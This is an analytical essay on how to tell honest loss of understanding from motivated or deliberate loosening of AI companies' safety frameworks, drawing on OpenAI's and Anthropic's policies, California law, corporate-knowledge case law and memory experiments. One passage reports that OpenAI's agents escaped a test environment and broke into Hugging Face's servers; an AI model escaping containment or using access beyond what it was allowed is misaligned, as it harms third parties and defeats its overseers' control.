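# Telling Genuine Institutional Forgetting from Motivated Reinterpretation of AI Safety Rules

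## Safety frameworks and the question a looser reading raises

A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes about its own most capable models. The developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards that must be in place before it continues developing or releases a model with those abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first such policy that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company writes its own rules and decides what they mean when a particular model comes up for release.

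Sometimes a company applies a rule less strictly than its wording or its drafters led others to expect. The staff applying it may have forgotten what the rule was for. They may have persuaded themselves that the more convenient reading is correct, or they may know what the drafters meant and deliberately interpret the rule differently. Or the drafters may have intended the looser reading all along, and outsiders misunderstood. These explanations look much alike from outside the company, so telling them apart requires evidence.

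### A threshold and its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of ability at which the framework requires safeguards for a model.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI says it worries that one actor with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. The matching provision, meaning a single rule of this kind, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it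 has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This provision was hypothetical for more than a year, until OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that its model Astra met the threshold, the first it had placed at that level. What the provision requires now matters a good deal, and its wording is open to interpretation. It does not make clear whether OpenAI must only have written a Critical standard or must also have built the safeguards. The framework elsewhere requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical system, which favours the second reading. It is also unclear whether the halt covers only the model that crossed the threshold or its successors too. The worked examples of safeguards in the 2025 text are for the High level, so a reader cannot look up what a Critical standard would contain. A company that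 chooses the less demanding answer on either point has adopted a looser reading, but the availability of such readings is not evidence that OpenAI adopted them.

The company wrote in 2025 that it would update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it said a rewrite was under way, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A provision's threshold also needs interpreting. Test scores inform the finding that a model has crossed it, but OpenAI also leaves room for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A company can therefore loosen a provision either by requiring weaker safeguards once a model crosses the threshold or by demanding stronger evidence before agreeing that it has crossed.

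### Who decides what a provision means

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, first reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. All other final decisions belong to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

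Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and the chair rotates. With terms this short, members may well not have been around when colleagues drafted a clause, though OpenAI allows reappointment for continuity. Because leadership appoints them, they also have some reason to care which answer it would like. The group must document its decisions and reasoning, so if OpenAI follows its procedure, there is a record of each contested reading. Employees may ask for a summary, and the public gets whatever OpenAI chooses to release, with any redactions it thinks necessary.

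Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer made judgment calls about interpretation, and changes to the text went to the board. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose part of the board. The trust gained new powers in April 2026, which Anthropic (2026) describes in the version history on its policy page. The trust can now request outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and it approves the reviewers. These powers let it check the company's findings about risk, but they don't include ruling on what a clause means.

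So both companies decide internally what a provision means. Brittney Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company safety policies, objects to this. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that when critics and OpenAI disagreed over whether the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex needed certain safeguards, no independent body could settle the matter before release.

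### Changing the words and changing the reading

A company that wants a weaker rule can rewrite it openly. An open amendment is a change to the text that the company announces as a change, and Anthropic has made many. It lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and for several of them it supplies a redline, a marked-up copy that shows which words were added and removed. Version 2.2, for instance, weakened one of the policy's security standards in May 2025 by altering a footnote. The standard had made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new footnote extended the exception to sophisticated insiders generally. Anyone who objected could point to the changed words. The same is true of version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

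If a company reinterprets a provision without changing its text, comparing versions of the document won't reveal the change. To notice it, an outsider has to know how the company applied the provision in an actual case and form an independent view of how it should have been applied. The company mostly controls access to information about how it applied the provision.

Anthropic's original policy named certain placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own. The company replaced those tasks without updating the policy. In October 2024 it disclosed the change in a review of its own compliance, conceding that an ambiguity in the old text "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and perhaps they were. But outsiders learned that anyone had chosen between two readings because Anthropic told them. The published policy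 would have looked the same if the company had never done the review or had kept it private.

The line between amending a rule and interpreting it blurs when companies say they are "clarifying" it. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic reworded a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress, because readers could take "progress" to mean either overall progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. The company said it meant the first, so this was an open amendment that settled how to read the existing rule. In a harder case, OpenAI wrote in its 2025 change log that it would "clarify" its focus on marginal risk. The corresponding passage lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk does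 not meaningfully rise. Readers can't tell from the word "clarify" whether this passage spells out an old understanding or adds a new permission.

### Why the cause matters

The reason a company broke its safety rules may seem irrelevant. If it released a model without a required safeguard, the risk to everyone else is the same whatever its staff were thinking.

The right remedy depends on why the company adopted the looser reading. If staff forgot what a provision meant, the repair is fairly easy. The company can write down what each clause is for, keep the drafting notes, and have departing staff brief their replacements. These steps do little to stop people who understood the clause and wanted to be rid of it. Constraining them would take someone outside the company with access to the facts and the power to say no. If the looser reading was right all along, the company only needs to write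 more clearly.

The distinction also affects blame. People who forgot what the rule meant may have been careless, but someone deceived the public if they knew what it meant, adopted a looser reading to avoid it, and then said the company had complied.

Gallagher would dispute part of this. Gallagher argues that the pressure to weaken commitments arises because competing companies write their own rules and grade themselves, and that the results are the same even when nobody is negligent. If so, outside enforcement is worth having whatever caused a particular lapse. That seems right, but an outside enforcer also needs to know what a clause was for. Once that has been forgotten, an auditor has only the same ambiguous sentence to work from as everyone else, and Gallagher concedes that auditing is of little use when the standards themselves are hollow.

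### What California law adds

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked mostly its reputation. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework or its management of catastrophic risk. It also may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety risks who report a violation of the act or a serious danger to the public, whether they report to the authorities or to someone inside the company with power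 to investigate. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

The act requires a company that changes the text of its safety framework to publish the change and justify it. If the company only reinterprets the text, it has on the face of it modified nothing and owes no justification. This, if anything, makes quiet reinterpretation more attractive than an honest amendment. The act's rule against misleading statements does cover interpretations, because a company that claims to comply is relying on some view of what compliance means. But the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so what the company's staff believed about a provision becomes a legal question as well as a moral one.

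OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* designates itself, not the Preparedness Framework, as the company's framework under the California act. The two overlap, and when OpenAI (2026) announced the new one in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document, which Gallagher judges significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the act, a loose reading of the older, more detailed rules may therefore not breach any duty to comply, though a false public statement about them might still count as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk.

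California has gone to court to enforce its laws against OpenAI, but the laws it cites first are older than SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. That September, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The state sued on November 16. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order new practices and make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable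 Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Whoever has to judge a looser reading, whether a court, a journalist or the company's own board, will be looking at fragments: a memo, a former employee's recollection, a suspicious date. The likelihood ratio is a way to say how much a fragment is worth. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another:

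likelihood ratio = P(evidence | explanation A) ÷ P(evidence | explanation B)

Suppose a reviewer finds that nobody now applying a provision can explain why it is there. Suppose also that this would happen in 60 of 100 cases where the staff had really forgotten what it meant, and in 20 of 100 cases where they knew and read around it, because some of them would feign ignorance. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. The finding is three times as likely if the staff forgot (60 ÷ 20), so the reviewer multiplies their earlier odds of forgetting by 3. A reviewer who thought the two explanations equally likely moves to 3 to 1 in favour of forgetting, or 75%. A reviewer who began at 4 to 1 against forgetting moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and still thinks it the less likely explanation.

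When the two probabilities are equal the ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were. This is easy to accept in the abstract and hard to remember in front of evidence that looks bad. Consider the complaint that a looser reading made the company's life easier. Of course it did. A looser reading is by definition one that demands less, so some saving of effort is certain whether the staff forgot, pretended or got the drafters exactly right. That a reading was convenient at all cannot tell these explanations apart. (How convenient, and when, are different questions.)

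Secrecy in a lawsuit is weak evidence that a company has something to hide, because companies facing a lawsuit tend to hand over as little as they can, whatever is in the files. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a company with damning records would hold back 90% of the time, and one with innocent records 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and someone who saw a 50% chance that the records were damning should raise it to about 53%.

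## Four explanations of a looser reading and what each predicts

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so it is useful only if they are distinct. To see how explanations of a looser reading can differ, suppose a safety framework says that "independent reviewers" must check a model's test results before release, and the company later decides that staff from one of its other teams count as independent. This is looser than reading "independent" to mean people from outside the company, who cost more and are harder to overrule.

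The drafters may have meant another team. If so, the company's reading is a faithful clarification, and people outside the company who expected more misread the clause. The other three explanations assume that the drafters meant outside reviewers. In a loss of understanding, the people now applying the clause don't know this, and their ignorance doesn't come from wanting to be free of the clause. In motivated forgetting, they sincerely believe that another team will do, but they believe it because it is convenient. Despite its name, this explanation also covers a newcomer who never knew the original meaning and settled on a convenient one. In knowing reinterpretation, they know the drafters wanted outside reviewers and use another team anyway.

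Whether a clarification is faithful depends only on what the drafters meant, so staff can adopt a faithful reading for bad reasons. An executive who believes the company is dodging its own rule may have adopted the reading the drafters intended. That reading doesn't weaken the clause, though colleagues would be wise to watch how the executive interprets the next one.

The drafters may never have agreed. Perhaps half wanted outside reviewers and half did not, and they settled on "independent" because both halves could accept the word. In that case, there is no original meaning on this point to forget or evade, and none of the four explanations fits.

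### Two borderline cases

Suppose the manager who has to arrange the review works two floors below the person who drafted the clause. Asking that person would take five minutes, but the manager appoints another team without asking.

The manager may not have asked the drafter because they didn't know who drafted the clause, because the convenient reading felt so natural that asking never came to mind, or because they suspected the drafter would insist on outsiders and preferred not to hear it. One way to tell these apart is to imagine asking the manager, just before the decision, to bet on what the drafter would say. A manager who would have bet on "outsiders" was avoiding the answer, which counts as knowing reinterpretation even though nobody confirmed the suspicion. If the manager would have bet confidently on "another team", they were sincere, but we would still need to find out whether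 convenience produced that confidence.

The hardest case to classify is a manager who would have put the odds near even. A manager who chose the cheaper option at those odds, without a five-minute check, did not act knowingly, but it is hard to call the choice innocent forgetting. American courts have some sympathy with the harsher view. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved telling jurors they could infer knowledge if a defendant had consciously avoided learning what the rules required.

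Suppose only three people at the company understood why the reviewers had to come from outside. All three leave within a year, nobody asks them for a handover note, and their successors honestly believe that another team is fine. The successors have lost the original understanding, but under the definition, whether that loss is genuine also depends on what management did to cause it. If the three left for better jobs and the company is bad at handovers generally, the loss is genuine. If executives pushed them out because they kept insisting on clauses like this one, a wish to be free of the clause caused the loss. Those executives knew what the clause meant and arranged for its future readers not to know, so this is knowing reinterpretation in two steps, even though the successors who carried out the second step did nothing wrong.

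Most real cases probably fall between accidental and deliberate forgetting. Management didn't plan to lose the knowledge, but it made no effort to keep it, as it would have if it had valued the clause. An investigator could check for this by comparing handovers. If departing engineers had to document the billing system in detail and departing safety staff had to document nothing, general sloppiness doesn't fully explain the loss. But the difference wouldn't prove that management placed little value on the clause, because companies document whatever fails visibly when neglected. A neglected billing system fails within days, while losing the rationale for a safety clause may cause no trouble for years.

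### When has "the company" forgotten?

In the handover example, the executives knew something their successors didn't, and it was unclear whose knowledge to count. American criminal law has faced the same difficulty, because many offences require a guilty state of mind and a corporation has no mind of its own.

In the Bank of New England case, federal rules required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough cashed two to four cheques with a single teller at the same branch. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but together they came to more, and he received the total as a single sum of cash. The bank filed no reports at the time. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, but McDonough and the two former head tellers charged alongside it were not convicted.

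The trial judge had told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew through their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. The bank objected that it invited the jury to convict a company for nothing worse than poor internal communication. The First Circuit rejected the objection, reasoning that large corporations divide knowledge into compartments and so can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew all the relevant facts. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review's online edition, explains the attraction of such a rule by pointing out that if only individual knowledge counted, managers could divide up the staff so that nobody ever knew enough to make the company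 guilty.

The case is a less pure example of the doctrine than its fame suggests. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jurors believed this, they did not need to combine what different employees knew. To find that the bank acted wilfully, they needed either an employee who wilfully failed to file or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank. The judge did not let them infer an intention to break the law by combining fragments from different employees.

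The doctrine appears only sporadically in case law, according to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), an article about the US Department of Justice by the law firm Covington. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticises the law for applying one doctrine of knowledge to every corporation, when the significance of knowing something varies with a corporation's size and industry. Diamantis thinks critics of the current law should borrow from social epistemology, the formal study of what it takes for a group to know something.

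To tell the four explanations apart, it makes more sense to start with what the people who made or approved the decision knew than to add up what everyone at the company knew. Adding up everyone's knowledge gives the wrong answer because the company would count as remembering a clause for as long as one drafter in a distant team remembered that the reviewers had to come from outside, even though the people who chose the reviewers may have had no idea. At OpenAI, the people to start with would be the members of the Safety Advisory Group and the executive who accepted their advice. An investigator can then ask who was in a position to correct them, and whether anyone gave that person the chance.

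Adding up what employees know can also suggest a reinterpretation where there was none. Suppose one employee knows that the clause demands outside reviewers, a second knows that insiders reviewed this model, and the two never speak. Their combined knowledge implies that the company knew it was breaking its rule, but nobody read the clause loosely, because nobody compared it with the facts.

The doctrine still gives a sensible answer about responsibility, since a company ought to organise itself to use information that its staff have. Several explanations can also hold at once in the same company. An executive may know what a clause meant, a committee may have sincerely talked itself into the executive's view, and the engineers who carry out the decision may never have heard of another reading. An accurate finding would list the people involved and the explanation that fits each.

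### Does convenience change what people remember?

People forget and people lie, so loss of understanding and knowing reinterpretation need no special defence. Motivated forgetting is harder to accept because it requires people to be sincere and self-serving at the same time, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect that they are just lying. Psychologists and economists have tested it by recording what people did and later paying them to remember it correctly.

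Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, ran five experiments with 3,190 people in all. Each participant decided five times how to split money with an anonymous partner. In a surprise test later, participants said how much they had given on average and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They tended to remember giving more than they had.

In the second and third experiments, participants stated what split they considered fair before choosing. Those who gave less than their own standard remembered being more generous than they were. The error was 0.54 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.30 in the third, where every percentage point of error reduced the bonus. Those who met their own standard showed no such bias, even if they had given little.

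Innocent guessing doesn't fully explain this pattern. Someone who can't remember a choice may guess that it was probably fair, even without wanting it to have been, because people usually do what they think is fair. But if that were the whole explanation, people who had given *more* than they thought fair should have remembered giving less than they actually gave, and they didn't.

Carlson and colleagues then tried to remove the motive. One group of 709 people chose freely, and a second group of 580 had to copy the choices of people in the first. Of the copiers, 408 said they felt no responsibility for the split, and their memories showed no bias, even when the split fell short of what they thought fair. Copiers who felt somewhat responsible still made the flattering error if the split violated their standard. This is good evidence that a wish to think well of oneself contributed to the error,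 although the researchers concede that people who felt responsible may have differed from the others in other ways. They also can't entirely rule out that some participants remembered correctly and accepted a small loss to claim otherwise, though that seems unlikely because the experiment was anonymous and its organisers could check every answer.

Saucet and Villeval (2019), in *Motivated Memory in Dictator Games*, found a narrower effect. They recruited 620 people in Lyon and made half of them "dictators", who chose between a selfish and an altruistic split in each of twelve games. After solving mazes for eight minutes, the dictators had to recall how much the other player had received. In the main version of the experiment, their answers were correct to within one unit 32% of the time after an altruistic choice and 23% of the time after a selfish one. When a computer made the choices instead,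 the gap disappeared (16% and 19%).

The statistical evidence for that gap is mixed. The difference between 32% and 23% was not significant in the most conservative test (p = 0.517), but it was in a regression that controlled for features of the games and the players. More selfish dictators also remembered less overall than less selfish ones (21% against 30%). Saucet and Villeval found that dictators paid for correct answers recalled altruistic choices better than those paid nothing for them (32% against 25%), but both groups recalled selfish choices about equally well.

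The two papers disagree about what kind of error convenience produces. Carlson's participants had false memories that flattered them. Saucet and Villeval's dictators had gaps in their memory, and when they got an amount wrong, they did not exaggerate it in their own favour any more than when the computer had chosen. This difference matters quite a lot for a safety rule, because staff who notice a gap in their understanding of a clause can ask about it, while staff with a false memory think they already know the answer. A gap can also become a false belief if someone fills it with the most comfortable guess and forgets that it was a guess.

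*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) provides the best evidence from a workplace. The researchers studied 239 store managers at a food and drink chain. The company ranked its managers every quarter, paid bonuses according to rank, sent everyone the full table and had senior managers go through it with them. About two months after one of these tables came out, the researchers asked the managers what their rank had been and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places. Of those asked, 56% remembered a rank more than ten places better than their true one, and 24% remembered one more than ten places worse. The average error was over 30 places in the flattering direction. The top performers, who had nothing to gain from misremembering, were quite accurate.

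Although the managers' memories were distorted, the ranks they remembered still correlated strongly with the real ones (0.71). If people treat rules the same way, motivated forgetting should shift their memory of a clause towards a reading that the text can barely support. It would be surprising if sincere people remembered a clause as saying the opposite of what it says.

Fernbach and Walters (2021) also found, in three studies of about 900 stock investors, that the investors remembered their past investments as better than they were. A working paper by Conlon on memory and beliefs cites several studies in which people with biased memories also have biased expectations.

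But studies do not always find this effect. Kouchaki and Gino found that people remember a story less accurately if they have imagined themselves cheating in it, though Carlson and colleagues note contrary evidence. Saucet and Villeval describe an earlier experiment by Li, in which people who had betrayed a partner's trust remembered their decision as well as people who had honoured it. More than 85% of Li's participants still recalled their choice after 43 days. Motivated forgetting seems real and moderate in size, but it may affect plain, memorable decisions less.

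It is uncertain how far these findings apply to safety rules. The participants misremembered their own behaviour or success, whereas a clause is usually written by other people, and misreading it doesn't flatter anyone. Two details suggest that the effect would be weaker for such a text. Carlson's copiers showed no bias when they didn't feel responsible, and the store managers were most accurate about a bonus that depended on a group of neighbouring stores. But people may also forget because forgetting will be useful. *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives* (2020) finds that people forget a misdeed more when forgetting helps with a decision still to come than when it only makes them feel better. A team that has to approve a release next month has that stronger motive.

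### Reading the same file from different sides

The experiment closest to interpreting a rule involves no forgetting. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the file of a legal dispute over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and had them bargain over a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Everyone read the same material, but some learned which side they would take before reading it and others afterwards. Learning their side first made people's judgments of a fair outcome more self-serving and made them less likely to settle.

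Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and reported results largely in line with the earlier ones. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed this line of research, much of it their own. They concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, and that bargainers settle more often after someone has tried to correct it. They also found the bias outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

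Staff who first study a clause when a release depends on it are like bargainers who already know their side. They can read every word carefully and still reach the convenient meaning without intending to cheat. That makes a sincere but biased reading more plausible than the memory experiments alone would. To test whether the looser reading requires a motive, an investigator can give the clause and its surrounding text to readers who don't know which answer would suit the company. If most of them find the looser reading natural, the staff needed no motive to reach it. If hardly any do, ordinary misreading becomes a less likely explanation, though it takes other evidence to tell a biased reader from a dishonest one.

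### When nobody remembers why

Staff sometimes defend a looser reading by pointing out that nobody can recall a reason for the stricter one. They argue, for example, that if outside reviewers had really mattered, someone would remember why. This can be a good argument, depending on how likely it is that someone would still remember a real reason.

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) derives the relevant formula in a model of self-deception, where a person can influence the chance of later remembering bad news. When that person recalls no bad news, they must weigh whether there never was any or they have forgotten it. A company that finds no reason for a clause must likewise weigh whether one existed and was forgotten.

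Let q be the chance, before anyone tries to remember, that the clause had no serious reason behind it. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that the staff would recall a serious reason if one had existed. Nobody recalling a reason can come about in two ways. With probability q there was no reason, and so nothing to recall. With probability (1 − q)(1 − λ) there was one, and the staff have lost it. The chance that there was no serious reason, given that nobody recalls one, is the first possibility as a share of both:

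P(no serious reason | nobody recalls one) = q ÷ (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

Suppose q is 0.3, so the clause probably did have a serious reason. If the drafters are still around and would almost certainly remember that reason (λ = 0.9), the formula gives 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or 0.81, so their failure to recall one makes it likely that there wasn't one. If most of them have left and λ is only 0.2, the formula gives 0.3 ÷ 0.86, or 0.35. That is barely above the initial 0.3, so after heavy turnover "nobody remembers why" is very weak evidence that the clause had no serious reason. The likelihood ratio, 1 ÷ (1 − λ), is 10 for the stable team and 1.25 for the depleted one.

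Turnover can lower λ quickly. Imagine six drafters, each with a 30% chance of remembering the reason, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them remembers is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If none does, the probability that the clause had no serious reason rises from 0.3 to about 0.78. Once five of them have left, λ is only 0.3, and the last drafter's blank look raises the probability to no more than 0.38. (People who work together tend to remember and forget the same things, so six colleagues are worth somewhat less than this calculation assumes.)

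Experiments on motivated memory suggest that λ is also lower when forgetting is convenient. Suppose a stable team would recall the reason for an inexpensive clause with probability 0.9, but for an expensive one with probability 0.6. For the expensive clause, the formula then gives 0.52 instead of 0.81. So the more a company wants to drop a clause, the less it should trust its failure to remember the reason for it. The people in Bénabou and Tirole's model allow for their own selective memory, but a company that still assumed λ = 0.9 after its drafters had left would assign a probability of 81% to a conclusion that warranted only 35%.

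A low λ doesn't show that there *was* a good reason. The reader still has to rely on q, so people who disagree about q will go on disagreeing unless the drafting notes record what the clause was for.

### What each explanation predicts

The experiments suggest that sincere staff with a motive to forget should understand some clauses better than others. If a company has simply lost people, the remaining staff should be about equally vague about all the clauses those people wrote. If convenience is responsible, they should be able to explain the clauses that are easy to follow and be vague or wrong about the burdensome ones. An investigator could ask the same staff about a dozen clauses of similar age and compare the answers. People who are only pretending not to know might produce the same pattern, so the test is better at distinguishing motivated forgetting from genuine loss than from dishonesty.

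A reminder may help with that. Suppose someone shows the staff a note in which the drafters say plainly that the reviewers must come from outside. Staff who no longer knew what the clause meant should be surprised, and then either hire outside reviewers or openly amend the rule. Staff who had persuaded themselves will probably resist for a while and question the note. Staff who knew all along will have learned nothing, and will probably look for another argument for the same result.

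The Bank of New England received such a reminder on August 7, 1984, when law enforcement officers told it specifically that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank had fifteen days to report a withdrawal, so it still had time to report the latest one, from July 31. It reported none of them until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it. The First Circuit held that the jurors could use this later conduct as evidence of the bank's state of mind during the earlier period, in part because the bank claimed it had failed to report by accident or mistake.

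That seems a fair inference, though not a certain one. An organisation under investigation may hold back a correction because a late one looks like a confession. A company that understood a rule perfectly well may also correct itself at once when caught, so a refusal to correct is usually better evidence than a correction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after a clear reminder 90% of companies that had genuinely lost a clause's meaning would correct themselves, and 45% of companies that had knowingly reinterpreted it would too. A correction is then only twice as likely from the forgetful company (90 ÷ 45), while a refusal is five and a half times as likely from the knowing one (55 ÷ 10).

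The table applies the same reasoning to the other kinds of evidence. Its entries are tendencies, and someone who knows what innocent forgetting looks like can try to imitate it.

| Explanation | Records | Testimony | Response to a reminder | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful clarification | Drafting notes already give the looser meaning | Drafters, including those who have left, support the company's reading | The company produces evidence of the original intent and keeps its reading | The reading predates any benefit from it | Other unclear clauses come out as their drafters meant, some strict and some loose |
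| Loss of understanding | Notes giving the stricter meaning are missing or unread, and nobody discusses alternatives | Current staff are vague about cheap and costly clauses alike; drafters recall a stricter purpose | Surprise, then a return to the stricter reading or an open amendment | The change follows departures and has no link to a release | Errors fall on both sides |
| Motivated forgetting | Staff look for support for one reading and stop when they find it | Staff are confident and sincere, but explain cheap clauses better than costly ones; drafters disagree with them | Resistance and requests for more proof, with some people giving way | The change comes once the clause starts to cost something | Errors mostly favour the company, within what the text can bear |
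| Knowing reinterpretation | Messages mention the stricter meaning, or staff take care to write little down | Explanations change as earlier ones fail, and some insiders contradict them | Delay, or a new argument for the same result | The change comes shortly before the clause would block something | Readings favour the company wherever much is at stake |

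## What internal records can show

Investigators use a company's internal records to learn what the drafters meant by a provision and what the people who later applied it knew about that meaning, though few documents are equally informative about both. The drafters' meaning determines whether a looser reading was a faithful clarification. If it wasn't, what the people applying the provision knew helps to distinguish loss of understanding from motivated forgetting and knowing reinterpretation.

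For either purpose, the most useful documents are contemporaneous records, which people made while writing or applying the provision and before anyone disputed its meaning. The people who wrote them could be wrong or sloppy, but they did not yet have a position to defend in a dispute. An old margin comment is therefore better evidence than what its writer recalls about it three years later.

### Records of what the drafters meant

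Drafts usually deserve the most weight, mostly because of the comments on them. For example, an earlier draft of the clause requiring "independent reviewers" might have said "reviewers from outside the company". The two texts alone wouldn't show why the wording changed. The drafters may have given up on requiring outsiders, in which case using another internal team is a faithful clarification, or they may have thought "independent" meant the same thing in fewer words. A comment beside the edit could settle it. "Fine, as long as they don't report to the product team" supports the looser reading, and "same meaning, shorter" supports the stricter one.

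Comments that clearly support the stricter reading rule out faithful clarification. They aren't yet evidence about the people who applied the clause, who may never have seen them. If the full drafting history survives and nobody in it discussed who the reviewers would be, the drafters may have had no view on it. A missing drafting history is much less informative, because companies lose old drafts for many reasons.

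The next records to consider are threat-model notes, in which the drafters describe how they expect harm to come about and how a safeguard would prevent it. If the drafters of this clause wrote that executives eager to launch could put pressure on anyone whose salary they control, another internal team would not serve the clause's purpose, even if the drafters never thought of using one. Such notes can also help with cases the drafters did not foresee, such as a consultancy that earns nearly all its income from the company. The consultancy is formally independent, but executives can put pressure on it in much the same way. If the drafters instead worried only about people reviewing their own work, another internal team would be enough.

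These notes deserve less weight than comments on the wording because drafters who fear pressure from executives may still settle for a clause that removes only some of it. A missing note is informative only if the company kept notes for the other clauses. In that case, the clause may have had no serious reason behind it, perhaps because someone copied it from another company's framework.

Records of how the company applied the same rule before are easier to find and also easier to read too much into. A company that hired outside reviewers for two models and used an internal team for the third has changed its practice. But companies sometimes do more than a rule requires, so an investigator should look for the reason staff gave at the time. A purchase request marked "outside review, required by the framework" is good evidence of how they understood the clause, while one marked "outside review,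 for extra credibility" is not. A company that used an internal team from the first model, when little depended on the answer, can reasonably argue that it never read the clause differently.

Records of how staff applied a rule in the past also help show what they knew. If the same people booked outside reviewers last year because the framework required them, and approve an internal team this year, turnover can hardly explain the change. They may have honestly changed their minds, but one would expect them to have written down why. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must document its reasoning, so a missing explanation there would be more suspicious than at a company with no such duty.

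### Records of what the staff knew

Document systems often log who opened a file and when. A manager who opened the drafters' memo the week before approving the internal team can't plausibly claim not to have known what it said, although opening a forty-page file doesn't prove that the manager read page 31. A manager who last opened it two years earlier could plausibly have forgotten.

A manager who never opened the memo may have forgotten it existed, may never have heard of it, or may have preferred not to know. It helps to check whether the manager read the drafting notes for other clauses. A habit of never consulting them would explain the omission, but it is suspicious if the manager consulted them for eleven clauses and skipped only the twelfth, expensive one. Even that pattern fits motivated forgetting about as well as deliberate avoidance, since people who feel sure of a convenient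 answer don't look it up.

Questions to drafters or lawyers are more revealing, because anyone who asks whether another team counts as independent knows that the answer is open. If the drafter replied that another team was what they had in mind, the reading is faithful. If the drafter said no and the manager went ahead without amending the rule, that is about as clear a record of knowing reinterpretation as files provide. A more evasive manager keeps asking other people after the first says no, and uses the reply that allows the launch.

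The wording of a question to lawyers matters too. "What does this clause require?" is a request for information, while "Could we defend using another team?" suggests that the person asking already suspects the clause requires something else, though cautious people put everything to lawyers that way. American companies can usually withhold their lawyers' advice, so an outsider may learn when a conversation took place but not what anyone said. A failure to ask matters more at a company where staff routinely consult lawyers.

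Messages about the burden of the stricter reading usually deserve the least weight, even though they look the most damning. A competent team discusses the burden of every requirement, including those it goes on to meet. A message such as "Outside review takes six weeks and we launch in four" does suggest that the staff had the stricter reading in mind, which is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of understanding, but they may still have thought that reading was mistaken.

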